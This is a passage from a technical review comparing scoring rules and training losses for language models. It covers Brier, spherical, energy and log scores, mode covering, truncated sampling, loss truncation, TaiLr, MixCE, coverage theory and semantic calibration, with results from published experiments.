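Label smoothing was limited to the log score. Shao and colleagues extended it to any scoring rule by mixing the score for the observed token with the average score over the whole vocabulary:

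$$S^{\epsilon}(p,i) = (1-\epsilon)\,S(p,i) + \frac{\epsilon}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S(p,j)$$

The expected smoothed score equals the ordinary expected score under the smoothed distribution $q^{\epsilon}$, so a strictly proper rule still has a single optimum, at $q^{\epsilon}$.

In practice, the smoothing had little effect under the Brier and spherical scores. Both are bounded, unlike the log score, so ignoring the extra term lowers a model's score very little. In the example with 32,000 tokens, a model that assigns 100% probability to the certain token falls short of the best expected score by 0.01 under the Brier rule and by about 0.0000002 under the spherical rule.

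To strengthen the incentive, Shao and colleagues added a logarithmic penalty for every token whose probability was below its minimum target of ε/*m*. The penalty disappears once all tokens reach the minimum, so the optimum stays the same. They tested the change on translations of TED talks from ten languages into English, with about 200,000 sentence pairs for each language. The average BLEU scores were:

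| Loss used for fine-tuning | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|
| None (log-trained model with label smoothing) | 33.91 | 33.91 |
| Without smoothing | 33.63 | 33.86 |
| With smoothing | 33.80 | 33.89 |
| With smoothing and the logarithmic penalty | 34.49 | 34.43 |

Models trained with the two bounded scores, Brier and spherical, outperformed the log-trained model only after Shao and colleagues restored part of the log score for the least probable tokens. This is fairly direct evidence that bounded losses do little to make a network maintain small probabilities. However, the tail in this experiment is artificial, because label smoothing gives every token the same minimum target probability, whether or not the token ever occurs in that context.

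### Changing the softmax

The Brier score's weak gradient on improbable tokens comes from combining it with the softmax, and other combinations avoid this. The α-entmax functions are an alternative to the softmax that also turn raw scores into probabilities, but they can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Shao and colleagues prove that the loss normally used with α-entmax is equivalent to the power score, up to a change of scale, as long as the observed token has a probability above zero. Setting α to 2 gives the Brier score. Researchers who trained translation and text-generation models with the α-entmax loss in 2019 and 2020 were therefore already using losses related to the Brier score.

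With this combination, the gradient on the observed token's raw score is $1-p_i$, the same as for the log score with a softmax. It does not vanish when $p_i$ is zero, so using the Brier score doesn't have to slow learning. However, the log loss is infinite whenever a token that the model gave zero probability occurs.

A similar name has caused some confusion about the spherical score. The "spherical softmax" that de Brébisson and Vincent (2015), in *An Exploration of Softmax Alternatives Belonging to the Spherical Loss Family*, tested is another replacement for the softmax. It squares each raw score, adds a small constant and divides by the total:

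$$p_i = \frac{z_i^2 + \epsilon}{\sum_j (z_j^2 + \epsilon)}$$

De Brébisson and Vincent then trained the network with the ordinary log loss. They were mainly interested in speed, since the time needed to update the output layer no longer depends on the size of the vocabulary. On the small Penn Treebank corpus, perplexity was 149.2 with the spherical softmax and 126.7 with the ordinary softmax. On a corpus of 0.8 billion words, the best perplexities were 29.4 and 19.2, respectively. In a single run on small photographs sorted into ten categories, the spherical softmax had a slightly lower error rate (8.37% against 8.52%), and they could not explain why the ordinary softmax did better when there were many more possible answers. None of these results is evidence about the spherical score, which keeps the softmax and changes the loss.

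A follow-up paper, *The Z-loss* (de Brébisson and Vincent, 2016), introduced a loss that doesn't use probabilities. It measures how many standard deviations the correct word's raw score is above the average of all the raw scores. On the Penn Treebank, a network trained with the Z-loss was more likely than one trained with log loss to rank the correct word among its top 5, 10 or 100 guesses. But the network doesn't produce probabilities, so its perplexity and calibration can't be measured. In the same comparison, squared error applied directly to the raw scores, an older relative of the Brier loss, gave the worst rankings of all the losses tested.

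### Results with sampling

Two trials from 2026 compared text generated by models trained with the Brier and log losses. In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained OPT-125M, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-1.3B on a small collection of Wikipedia articles, apparently starting from the published versions of these models. They sampled continuations of passages from four datasets and compared them with human text using Mauve, which measures how closely two collections of text resemble each other and has a best score of 1.

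The plain Brier loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy. Its Mauve score was lower in eight of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, equal in two and higher in two. The largest gap was for OPT-125M, which scored 0.67 with the Brier loss and 0.80 with cross-entropy on one of the Wikipedia test sets. Most of the other differences were within the margin of error. This fits the suspicion that beam search had favored the Brier score in the translation experiments, although the tasks and models differ too much to confirm it.

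When Cen and colleagues inserted synonyms at random places in the preceding text, both during training and while the model was writing, both losses gave better results, and the Brier loss now had a higher Mauve score than cross-entropy in eleven of the twelve combinations. For GPT-2 on a set of web pages, the Brier loss scored 0.67 and cross-entropy 0.57. Cen and colleagues were testing the synonyms and don't explain why the Brier loss gained more from them. The reversal suggests that small differences between the losses depend on the rest of the training procedure.

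The second trial used a different kind of language model. Flow models start from random noise and refine all the words of a passage together over many steps, predicting a probability distribution for every position at each step. Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, took two small flow models, with 140 million and 171 million parameters, and trained each for about 614 million more tokens with either cross-entropy or the Brier loss. They measured how predictable GPT-2 found the generated text, which they call generative perplexity, and how well the flow models themselves predicted human text. Lower is better in both cases:

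| Training data and loss | Generative perplexity | Perplexity on human text (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, cross-entropy | 53.6 | 38.4 |
| Web pages, Brier | 34.9 | 41.6 |
| News sentences, cross-entropy | 89.9 | 46.4 |
| News sentences, Brier | 80.1 | 55.5 |

As in the translation experiments, the Brier loss improved the output by an outside measure while the log loss on human text got worse. A second estimate of perplexity on human text was slightly better with the Brier loss for web pages but still worse for news sentences. Generative perplexity is an imperfect measure of quality because a model can lower it by writing bland or repetitive text. Jiang and colleagues also tested a squared error on the vectors that represent words, which can give different sets of token probabilities the same score. This loss lowered generative perplexity on web pages to 43.7, so the improvement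 does not seem to require a strictly proper score for tokens.

### Five rules for training a forecaster

Turtel and colleagues measured calibration, though on a task far from pretraining. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, in runs that differed only in the scoring rule. For each question, the model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned in writing and ended with a probability. It made eight attempts per question, and training reinforced those that scored above their average.

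Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, Turtel and colleagues used two rules from the beta family, which lets its designer choose the probabilities that count most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%. The results on 965 new questions were:

| Scoring rule used in training | Calibration error (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
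|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.0434 | 0.1653 | −0.5132 |
| Brier | 0.0568 | 0.1648 | −0.5185 |
| Spherical | 0.0538 | 0.1680 | −0.5273 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.0449 | 0.1677 | −0.5223 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0954 | 0.1731 | −0.5536 |
| No further training | 0.1099 | 0.1861 | −0.5585 |

The Brier score here is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A forecaster who always answered 27%, the share of events that happened in the training set, would have a calibration error of only 0.015 but a Brier score of 0.204.

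Four of the five rules cut calibration error by about half or more, and the differences among the four were much smaller than that. Beta(2,8) came close to the log score and had a slightly lower calibration error when Turtel and colleagues used only one forecast per question. The log score's advantage therefore seems to come from weighting low probabilities heavily, which other proper rules can also do. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so low probabilities were often right.

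The main comparison used one training run per rule. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. On average, the log-trained models had lower calibration error (0.0426 against 0.0655) and a slightly lower Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). The two groups' calibration errors overlapped, with the worst log-trained run at 0.0632 and the best Brier-trained run at 0.0589. In the main comparison, the Brier-trained model also wrote more than twice as much text per forecast as the log-trained model, so the two conditions used different amounts of computing power.

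The study supports the conclusion that strictly proper rules can produce differently calibrated models when training is limited, even though they all reward honest probabilities. This should also hold for pretraining, but the study's ranking of the rules is harder to apply there. Its questions had only two outcomes, which makes the Brier score as local as the log score, so the experiment could not test the effect of locality. Turtel and colleagues also limited all forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which capped the log penalty at 6.9, whereas the log loss used in pretraining has no cap. Finally, the rules scored a probability that the model wrote in its answer, whereas a pretraining loss scores the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens.

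### Pretraining with the energy score

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest pretraining experiment with a proper loss other than cross-entropy, described in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.82 billion parameters on a corpus of about 230 billion tokens. To save computation, these models, called CALM, predict several tokens at once. A separate small network compresses each group of tokens, usually four, into a list of 128 numbers, and the language model predicts the next list. There are infinitely many possible lists, so the model cannot use a softmax to give each one a probability and cannot be trained with cross-entropy.

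CALM models learn from the energy score instead, which requires only samples. If *x*, *x′* and *x″* are independent samples from the model's distribution *P* and *y* is the true outcome, the score is

$$S(P,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\|x'-x''\|^{\alpha} - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-y\|^{\alpha}$$

The first term rewards samples that differ from one another, and the second rewards samples that are close to the truth. If we apply the energy score to single tokens and set the distance between any two different tokens to 1, it becomes $2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2 - 1$, which is the Brier score minus 1.

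The score is strictly proper for any α between 0 and 2. At 2 it is proper but not strictly proper, because a model can then get the best score by matching only the average of the data. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) explains this in an earlier application to images. In the CALM experiments, a small model scored 4.70 on a test of prediction quality when α was 1, 4.30 when it was 1.75, and 0 when it was 2.

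That test, BrierLM, is based on the Brier score. The evaluator draws two samples from the model, adds a point for each one that matches the true text, and subtracts a point if the two match each other. The average over many trials is the Brier score. BrierLM combines the results for sequences of one to four tokens into a number between 0 and 100, and it works for ordinary language models as well as for CALM. The largest CALM model scored 8.53, compared with 8.98 for an ordinary Transformer with less than half as many parameters. However, CALM needed 13% less computation to train.

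CALM's efficiency comes from predicting four tokens at a time. When Shao, Li and colleagues made it predict one token at a time, it needed more computation than an ordinary Transformer and still scored lower. We can't attribute this gap to the energy score alone, because the model was also predicting a list of numbers instead of choosing from a vocabulary. The small compression network was still trained with cross-entropy. The experiment shows that a different strictly proper loss can train a language model of moderate size, but it doesn't isolate the loss's effect on rare text or measure calibration or hallucination.

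Shao, Li and colleagues checked BrierLM by calculating it alongside cross-entropy at many points during the training of ordinary Transformers. The two were almost perfectly correlated, at −0.966 (negative because BrierLM rises as the loss falls). These Transformers were all trained with cross-entropy, and their Brier scores improved along with it, whereas the translation models that switched to the Brier score partway through training improved on one measure and got worse on the other.

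## How cross-entropy treats rare text: mode covering and errors in the tail

Cross-entropy sets no limit on the penalty for giving too little probability to text that occurs, so training strongly pushes a model to put some probability on everything in its corpus. It pushes much less strongly against putting probability on text that never occurs. If a model moves 1% of its probability to nonsense, taking it proportionally from all the tokens that can occur, its average loss rises by only 0.01 per token. A model that cannot fit its corpus exactly therefore tends to spread probability over everything that occurs and over the gaps between. This tendency is called mode covering, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. The opposite tendency, mode seeking, is to concentrate probability on one or a few peaks and ignore the rest.

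### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The KL divergence that cross-entropy minimizes, from the data to the model, is also known as the forward KL, and the divergence in the other direction is the reverse KL. With *q* for the data and *p* for the model, they are

$$\text{forward: } \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The forward divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs. Under the reverse divergence, the model can ignore such an outcome with little penalty, because the term for that outcome is zero when $p_i$ is zero. The reverse divergence becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to an outcome that never occurs.

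Suppose three words can fill a gap in a sentence, and a model has only two settings. It can give each word a third of the probability, or give 98% to the first word and 1% to each of the others. The table compares these settings for two possible true distributions. Lower values are always better. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

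| Measure of error | Truth 49%, 2%, 49%: even spread | Truth 49%, 2%, 49%: single peak | Truth 70%, 2%, 28%: even spread | Truth 70%, 2%, 28%: single peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (log score) | 0.321 | 1.581 | 0.414 | 0.711 |
| Reverse KL | 0.681 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.289 |
| Brier | 0.147 | 0.471 | 0.235 | 0.151 |
| Spherical | 0.116 | 0.198 | 0.177 | 0.051 |
| Total variation | 0.313 | 0.490 | 0.367 | 0.280 |

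When the first and third words are equally common, the even spread is far better by forward KL, although it gives the rare middle word 17 times its true probability. The single peak is slightly better by reverse KL. The Brier and spherical scores also favor the even spread, so replacing the log score with another strictly proper rule does not by itself make a model mode-seeking. In the second case, where the third word is less common, the log score still favors the even spread, but the Brier and spherical scores favor the single peak. These two scores favor ignoring a smaller mode at higher probabilities than the log score does, as they do with rare tokens.

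Real networks are much more flexible than this. At a single position, a softmax can produce almost any distribution, and a model that matched the data would minimize every measure in the table. But the same parameters have to produce distributions for billions of different contexts, most of which occur only once in the corpus.

Developers cannot directly train with the reverse KL. Calculating it requires the true probability of each text the model generates, and a corpus contains only samples from the true distribution. No scoring rule has the reverse KL as its shortfall either, because the expected score is an average weighted by the true probabilities, whereas the reverse KL depends on their logarithms.

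### Measuring the tail with an artificial language

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to tell whether a model gives a rare sentence too much probability or too little. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by building an artificial language with known probabilities. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 network from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and defined the language as the network's output when sampled at a temperature of 0.85. The true probability of any sentence is then the product of the network's token probabilities. The sentence "to me, the fisheries are in the midst of a global financial crisis", for example, has a probability of about 10<sup>−18</sup>.

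They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 others. The learners were small and medium GPT-2 networks and an LSTM, an older kind of network. For each sentence *x*, the error was

$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{true}}(x)$$

All the learners gave most of the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall grew faster and faster as the sentences became rarer. After five passes through the data, the medium network's error fell to about zero on the training sentences, both rare and common, but it never fell that low on new sentences.

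Part of this result was inevitable, because the average error over sentences drawn from the language is exactly minus the forward KL, which makes it negative for any imperfect model, whatever the loss. LeBrun and colleagues did not find that the lost probability had gone to common sentences. They also tested 15 million mostly ill-formed strings, made by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens in the test sentences up to 30 times. The model's estimates were about right for strings with a few changes and much too high for strings with more. It also overestimated strings of random tokens. A softmax gives every string some probability, but that alone cannot explain the overestimates, because the artificial language itself came from a network with a softmax.

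LeBrun and colleagues trained further models on 30 million sentences, with fresh ones in every round. The medium network's perplexity fell from 25.4 to 21.6 and the large network's reached 21.3. The underestimation shrank but leveled off before it disappeared. Networks that OpenAI had pretrained on real text showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on the artificial language. Across four versions of the language with temperatures from 0.70 to 1.15, the models were least accurate on the version with the lowest temperature, which was the most predictable. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that language models tend to spread probability too evenly.

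This is the best direct evidence of excess probability in the tail, but all the models were trained with cross-entropy, so the experiment cannot show whether another loss would have done better. The artificial language is also probably less structured than English, as LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge, and the largest network had fewer than a billion parameters.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a much larger model. The closest recent work is *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that controls for word frequency. In every base model tested, the log probability per word of the grammatical sentences fell steadily as their words became rarer, by 2.58 points on average between the groups with the most and least frequent words. But sentences with rare words should be less probable, and without knowing their true probabilities, we can't tell whether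 the models' estimates were too low.

### Cutting off the tail when generating text

Even a small excess of probability in the tail can spoil a long text. If 1% of a model's probability at each step is on tokens that make no sense, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Most systems therefore use truncated sampling, which sets the probability of the least likely tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p or nucleus sampling, introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* set to 0.9, a model that assigns 66.5% to Canberra, 24.5% to Sydney and 9.0% to Melbourne would write Canberra 73% of the time, Sydney 27% and Melbourne never.

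*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains why truncation works by analogy with older n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of which words followed the previous few in a corpus. Most sequences have a count of zero, which would make the log loss infinite, so developers smooth these models by giving every word a little extra probability. Text from an unsmoothed model is locally coherent, but text from a model smoothed evenly over the vocabulary turns into nonsense. Once the smoothed model draws a word that never followed the preceding ones, it has no counts for the new sequence, so its next prediction comes entirely from the smoothing. On this view, a neural network trained with cross-entropy has learned a smoothed version of the true distribution, and truncation removes the smoothing.

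Finlayson and Koller (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the idea some mathematical support by proving that discarding all tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero. For example, if a model's distribution is 90% the true distribution and 10% a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens, an impossible token has a probability of exactly 0.000002, so any token above that level must be possible. In practice, nobody knows exactly where that level is, and real tokens with tiny probabilities are only just above it, so a threshold high enough to be safe also removes some real text. The guarantee also does not cover factual accuracy, since a false date can be a possible continuation.

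Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, measured what truncation costs. They trained a model to write headlines for news articles and evaluated the results with HUSE, a score that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities. A score near 1 means that a classifier can hardly tell the model's headlines from human ones. HUSE has separate components for quality and diversity:

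| Method of generating headlines | Overall | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Top-p (*p* = 0.9) | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Top-k (*k* = 100) | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

Truncation improved the quality of individual headlines but reduced diversity by about a third or more, and the overall score fell. Every method in the table used the same trained model, so the differences come only from how Kang and Hashimoto sampled text from it.

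Truncation also considers only one token at a time. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, criticize top-p, top-k and similar methods for this, because a fairly probable token can still lead into repetition or gibberish. Their alternative, EPIC, estimates how unpredictable the text would become after each candidate token and adjusts the token's probability accordingly. In evaluations by language models, EPIC's creative writing ranked above that of the truncation methods, and EPIC also did better on mathematics problems.

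All these methods leave the trained model unchanged. Its probabilities remain available and may be well calibrated, but the system no longer generates text with those probabilities.

### Losses built to reduce covering

Other researchers have tried to stop the model from learning the unwanted tail. Three of their losses modify cross-entropy to give improbable examples less weight, and none of the three is still a proper scoring rule.

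Loss truncation, the proposal of Kang and Hashimoto, ignores the examples that the model finds hardest. Training starts with ordinary cross-entropy, because at first every example has a high loss. The procedure then keeps a running estimate of the distribution of losses and sets the loss to zero for the worst fraction *c* of examples. The justification is a bound on the total variation between the model $p$ and the data $q$:

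$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_c \,\|\, p) + 2c + c^2$$

Here $q_c$ is the data with the fraction *c* removed. If a model fits 95% of the data perfectly but gives the other 5% zero probability, the ordinary KL divergence is infinite, while the total variation is only 0.05. Setting *c* to 0.05 makes the bound finite.

Kang and Hashimoto wanted to reduce hallucination. They read 300 human-written headlines from the training data and found that 35% contained facts missing from the model's input, such as the day of an event. These headlines had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, so discarding high-loss examples removes many of them. With *c* set to 0.6, loss truncation raised the quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered diversity from 0.98 to 0.88, while the overall score rose slightly, from 0.55 to 0.58. When they also kept only the most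 probable tenth of the generated headlines, diversity fell to 0.12, but human raters gave these headlines 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.63 for human-written headlines, 3.51 for beam search from the ordinary model and 2.96 for plain sampling.

Kang and Hashimoto blame the log loss for invented facts, but a model that perfectly minimized the Brier score would add unsupported details as often as the human writers did. Loss truncation avoids this only because it no longer trains the model to match its data.

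TaiLr, from Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, reduces the weight of improbable tokens gradually instead of dropping whole examples. For an observed token with probability $p_i$, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\left(\frac{p_i}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,p_i}\right)\log p_i$$

where the training procedure treats the fraction in parentheses as a fixed weight. If γ is 0, the weight is always 1 and the loss is cross-entropy. If γ is 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.91, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.01. In practice the weight also has a minimum, so that an untrained model can start learning.

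MixCE, from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, starts from a mixture of forward and reverse cross-entropy:

$$\text{loss} = -\eta \sum_i q_i \log p_i \;-\; (1-\eta)\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The second sum again requires the unknown true probabilities. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the logarithm of the true probability with the probability itself, which they can estimate from samples, and apply the result to tokens instead of whole texts. After these approximations, the method multiplies the usual log-loss gradient by $\eta + (1-\eta)\,p_i$, which gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

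Because TaiLr and MixCE both multiply the log gradient by a weight *w* that depends only on $p_i$, we can work out which scoring rule each one uses. The score must have a slope of $w(p)/p$, and integrating gives

$$S_{\text{TaiLr}} = \frac{\log\bigl(\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,p_i\bigr)}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{MixCE}} = \eta \log p_i + (1-\eta)\,p_i$$

Both scores are local, and the log score is essentially the only proper local rule, so neither is proper unless γ is 0 or η is 1. At the other extreme, with γ at 1 or η at 0, both turn into the plain probability of the observed token, the rule that rewards a forecaster for putting 100% on Canberra. In between, they reward a milder exaggeration. The table shows the probabilities that would minimize each loss for the Australian sentences, 70% of which name the right capital:

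| Loss | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Brier or spherical | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Loss truncation, *c* = 0.1 | 77.8% | 22.2% | 0% |
| TaiLr, γ = 0.1 | 82.2% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| MixCE, η = 0.5 | 78.9% | 14.4% | 6.7% |

Training with one of these losses thins the tail but makes the model less calibrated to the corpus. In this example, it also makes the model more likely to give the correct answer, because most of the sentences are correct. If most people wrote Sydney, the same losses would make the error more likely.

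Ji and colleagues compared TaiLr with cross-entropy on an artificial language. They followed the design of LeBrun and colleagues but used much smaller networks and only 10,000 training sentences of image captions. Text from the TaiLr model was more probable in the true language (a perplexity of 26.9, against 31.6 for cross-entropy), and the model overestimated the probability of corrupted sentences less. The two models predicted new sentences about equally well, with perplexities of 22.4 for TaiLr and 22.6 for cross-entropy. This is evidence that changing the loss can shrink the spurious tail, at least in a small model with little data.

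They also tried the losses on three practical tasks:

| Loss | Translation (BLEU) | Headlines (ROUGE-L) | Stories (Mauve, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 34.27 | 35.70 | 56.4 |
| Loss truncation | 34.48 | 35.85 | 45.4 |
| TaiLr | 35.05 | 36.24 | 64.6 |

Loss truncation did badly on stories because it discarded long examples, which have a high total loss even if every sentence in them is good, and the model learned to write short texts. TaiLr's best γ was about 0.1 for translation but only 0.00001 for stories, so the loss has to stay closer to cross-entropy when a text can continue in more ways.

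Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on three kinds of English text. With plain sampling, human judges preferred text from the models trained with MixCE, and its diversity was closer to that of human text. But with tuned top-p sampling, the models trained with cross-entropy produced text of similar quality. Tuning the sampling can therefore provide much of the benefit of MixCE without retraining, though the MixCE models needed less truncation.

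### Reshaping the loss during pretraining

The experiments with these three losses used small models or fine-tuning. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to pretraining, with models of 1 to 20 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. They asked which base models improve most in later reinforcement learning. A common assumption is that a broader distribution helps because the model will try a wider range of solutions.

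They start by rewriting cross-entropy as a form of reinforcement learning. Imagine that the model draws a token and receives a reward of $1/p_i$ if it matches the text and nothing otherwise. A rare token is seldom drawn but earns a large reward, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the average update is the ordinary log-loss gradient. Wu and colleagues then change the rewards in two ways. The first replaces the reward for the correct token with

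$$\left(\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{(1-p_i)^{\beta}}$$

which is the same as multiplying the log gradient by a weight of $p_i^{\,1-(1-p_i)^{\beta}}$. A β of 0 gives cross-entropy, a negative β makes the distribution more concentrated, and a positive β makes it flatter. The second change adds a reward or penalty for wrong tokens, depending on whether they are among the model's 100 most likely ones. One setting has a penalty of 0.1 for wrong tokens outside the top 100.

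These losses are not proper either, but the changes are small. With β at −0.25, the concentrated setting in the experiments, the weight is at most about 14% above cross-entropy's, and the best probabilities in the Australian example would be 70.9%, 19.6% and 9.5%. The penalty on the tail lowers the best probability for each token outside the top 100 by about 9%. This may be why final perplexity was similar under all the settings.

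The changes did not help the 1-billion-parameter model. After pretraining, its average over 19 benchmarks was 31.4 with β at −0.25, 31.6 with cross-entropy and 31.1 with β at 0.5. In larger models, the settings that concentrated probability or penalized the tail did better than cross-entropy, and the advantage persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In the 4-billion and 10-billion models, a β of −0.25 beat a β of 0.5 in average accuracy, majority-vote accuracy, and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. The tail penalty gave the best results in the 10-billion model.

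The last of these measures did not favor the flatter distribution, even though 64 attempts give a model many chances to explore. The models that started with flatter distributions lost diversity early in reinforcement learning, and their answers became much shorter. Wu and colleagues conclude that precision in pretraining gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. They did not test calibration or hallucination, and they measured the effect of reinforcement learning only on mathematics, where much of the tail consists of mistakes.

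### Why later training may need the tail

Mode covering can also be useful, because a method that picks the best of several answers can only choose from answers the base model produces. If a correct solution has a 1% probability on each attempt, a model that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of finding it at least once. If the probability is 0.01%, the chance is only 1%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a theory of why pretraining with cross-entropy prepares a model so well for later training. They define a model's coverage profile as

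$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of true responses that the model gives at most 1/*N* of their true probability, so lower is better. They prove that Best-of-N, which generates *N* responses and keeps the best one, succeeds if and only if this share is low, provided that the pretraining data contains good responses.

Forward KL limits this share directly:

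$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}{\log(N/e)}$$

With a KL divergence of 1 and an *N* of 1,000, the model gives at most 17% of responses a thousandth or less of their true probability. But the KL divergence of whole texts generally grows with their length, so for long responses the bound soon exceeds 100% and is useless. The main theorem of Chen and colleagues shows that coverage can be good even then. If the true probability of a training example is *N* times the model's, the model's loss on it is higher than the true distribution's by log *N*, or 6.9 when *N* is 1,000. A model with many such examples would have a noticeably higher total loss than the true distribution, so it could not minimize cross-entropy. The proof depends on the log loss growing without limit as a probability shrinks. The same argument would not work for the Brier score, which is bounded.

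Cross-entropy can enforce coverage only of text in the training sample. A response with a true probability of 0.1% has a 61% chance of being absent from 500 samples. A model that estimated probabilities only by counting would then give that response zero probability, which would make its KL divergence infinite even though the response accounts for only 0.1% of the true distribution. This is why Chen and colleagues consider coverage a better guide to later success than the loss. In their experiments on finding paths through graphs, KL divergence improved throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted success over many attempts.

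The theory has two limits. Its main results assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data exactly, whereas mode covering is usually explained by the lack of such a setting. Chen and colleagues also prove that coverage is necessary for Best-of-N but not for reinforcement learning, whose minimal requirements remain unknown.

The results of Wu and colleagues fit this theory better than they first appear to. With β at −0.25, the weight on a very improbable token is almost exactly 1, so the loss still grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. The penalty on tokens outside the top 100 divides their probabilities by only about 1.1. A solution that needs one such token would take 10% more attempts to find, and one that needs ten would take about 2.6 times as many. Loss truncation is riskier for later training because it can teach a model to give a rare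 but correct solution zero probability, so that no number of attempts would find it.

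## Why models trained only on cross-entropy are often calibrated

A model that assigns some probability to nonsense can still give reliable probabilities for its answers to questions. Many base models do, even though nothing in their training refers to answers or confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple proposed an explanation in November 2025 and tested it on dozens of models. They argue that correcting any calibration error would lower the loss, so a well-trained model should have few errors that are easy to correct.

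### Measuring confidence by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1, and the share of the largest group with the same meaning is the model's confidence. In the model's full distribution, the probability of group *k* is the total probability of all the responses *z* that belong to it:

$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=k} p(z)$$

Here $B(z)$ is the group that contains response $z$. If 35 of 50 responses mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model answers Paris with 70% confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if about 70% of its answers with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels.

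This property concerns only the most common answer, so a semantically calibrated model could still give the wrong probabilities to other answers, such as Rome and Berlin. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect models to be calibrated for every possible answer, because even estimating that kind of calibration takes too much computation when there are many answers.

### How a calibration error raises the loss

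Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which its confidence is 70%. On each of these questions, we could multiply the probability of every response in the largest group by 0.643 and rescale all the probabilities so that they add to 1. The largest group's share would fall to 60%, and every other response would become a third more likely. When the largest group is right, the log loss rises by log(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. When it is wrong, the loss falls by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. The average change per question is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023, so the loss falls overall. The correction depends only on the model's confidence, so we can apply it without knowing which answers are wrong.

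A model is locally loss-optimal for a family of adjustments if none of them would lower its average loss on new data. The relevant family here consists of all rules that multiply the largest group's probability by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale, where τ is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly semantically calibrated if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for this family. To see why, consider all the questions with confidence *c*, and let *a* be the share that the model gets right. The adjustment changes the average loss on them by

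$$\Delta(\tau) = \log\bigl(1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,c\bigr) - a\tau$$

The slope of this function at τ = 0 is *c* − *a*, so if confidence and accuracy differ, a small change in τ in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the function is convex, no change in τ lowers the loss.

A model can be locally optimal even if its predictions carry very little information, like those of a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day.

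### Whether the argument needs cross-entropy

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) established the link between calibration and local optimality for yes/no predictions in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. They prove that, under any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its predictions would lower its expected loss. For example, if an event happens 60% of the time when the predictor gives it 70%, changing the 70% to 60% lowers the expected loss, by the definition of a strictly proper loss.

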